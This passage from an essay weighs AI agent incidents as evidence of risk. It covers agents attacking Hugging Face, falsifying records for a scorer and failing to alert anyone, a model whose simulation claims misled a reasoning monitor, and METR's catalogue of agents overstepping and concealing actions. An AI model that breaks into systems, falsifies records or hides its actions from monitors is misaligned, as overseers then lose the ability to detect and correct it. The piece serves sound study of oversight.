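
How an incident ended matters more than the fact that it ended, because the ending is evidence for a safeguard only if the safeguard stopped the agent. If the agent stopped for some other reason, the safeguard remains untested. Most of the runs that attacked Hugging Face ended early for unknown reasons, so only the company's final lockout of the remaining agents counts as a success for a safeguard.

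The best evidence that control works comes from Anthropic. After finding its fourth incident, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This suggests that serious incidents were rare at Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of how agents behave when they have an opportunity to break in, because most of the runs probably offered none.

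Anthropic also tested whether its current safeguards would have prevented the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated claims about a simulation also misled the monitor. That failure is more worrying than the others because the flaw that led the model to cause harm also caused a check on it to fail.

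### Warning shots and false alarms

People call an event a warning shot when it reveals a danger while doing little harm and early enough for them to act. A false alarm makes people more afraid without giving them good reason. We can't tell the two apart by how the public reacts. In September 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, a YouGov poll found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. A vivid incident might have produced a similar result even if it revealed little, and the public might have missed a more revealing incident because it was technical.

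An incident should raise someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe only if it was more likely to happen in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An event three times as likely in the dangerous world changes the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. An event equally likely in both worlds leaves the estimate at 10%, however much damage it does. Another deleted database would now leave the estimate unchanged, because people expect more of them whether or not a catastrophe is coming.

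| Question about an incident | Answer that should raise the estimate | Answer that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Were the usual safeguards on? | Yes, and the agent got past them | Yes, and they stopped it |
| Whom did the agent try to deceive? | People investigating it | Nobody, though it had the chance |
| Did its aim outlast the task? | Yes | No |
| What happened after a repair? | The behaviour returned by another route | It did not return, though agents had the chance |
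| How did people find out? | By luck, or from a victim | From the developer's own monitoring, within hours |
| Did other agents report it? | They saw it and kept quiet | One of them alerted a person |

The Hugging Face breach is mixed evidence. The behaviour returned after a repair, OpenAI learned of the attack late, and METR found that hardly any agents considered alerting a person and none did. But some of the usual safeguards were off, the falsified records were aimed at an automated scorer, and the agents had no known purpose beyond the test. The breach should still raise most people's estimates, especially if they had assumed that agents wouldn't cooperate against their instructions. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case should raise them much less, because that model did respond to clues that its attack was unauthorised.

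Changes in how agents conceal their actions would be the most informative. METR has catalogued 44 incidents, starting before the summer's disclosures, and scored each for how far the agent knowingly overstepped and how hard it tried to hide this. In 25 cases the agent did some of both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its records. If agents did either of these things regularly, and for a purpose other than their assigned task, the second premise would have much better support. If newer models had the same opportunities and instead reported the problem, that would be good evidence against the third premise.

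A warning shot can also make a catastrophe less likely, if people act on it. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it copy itself out of control, and within hours it had infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the network. The response led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Foundation for American Innovation offers as a model for dealing with rogue agents. The organisers announced the team within five weeks, but it began with four part-time workers, and the international network that grew from it took until about 2005 to build. If Cotra is right about how soon agents could hide inside an AI company, a similar effort now would have only months before the warnings became harder to see.
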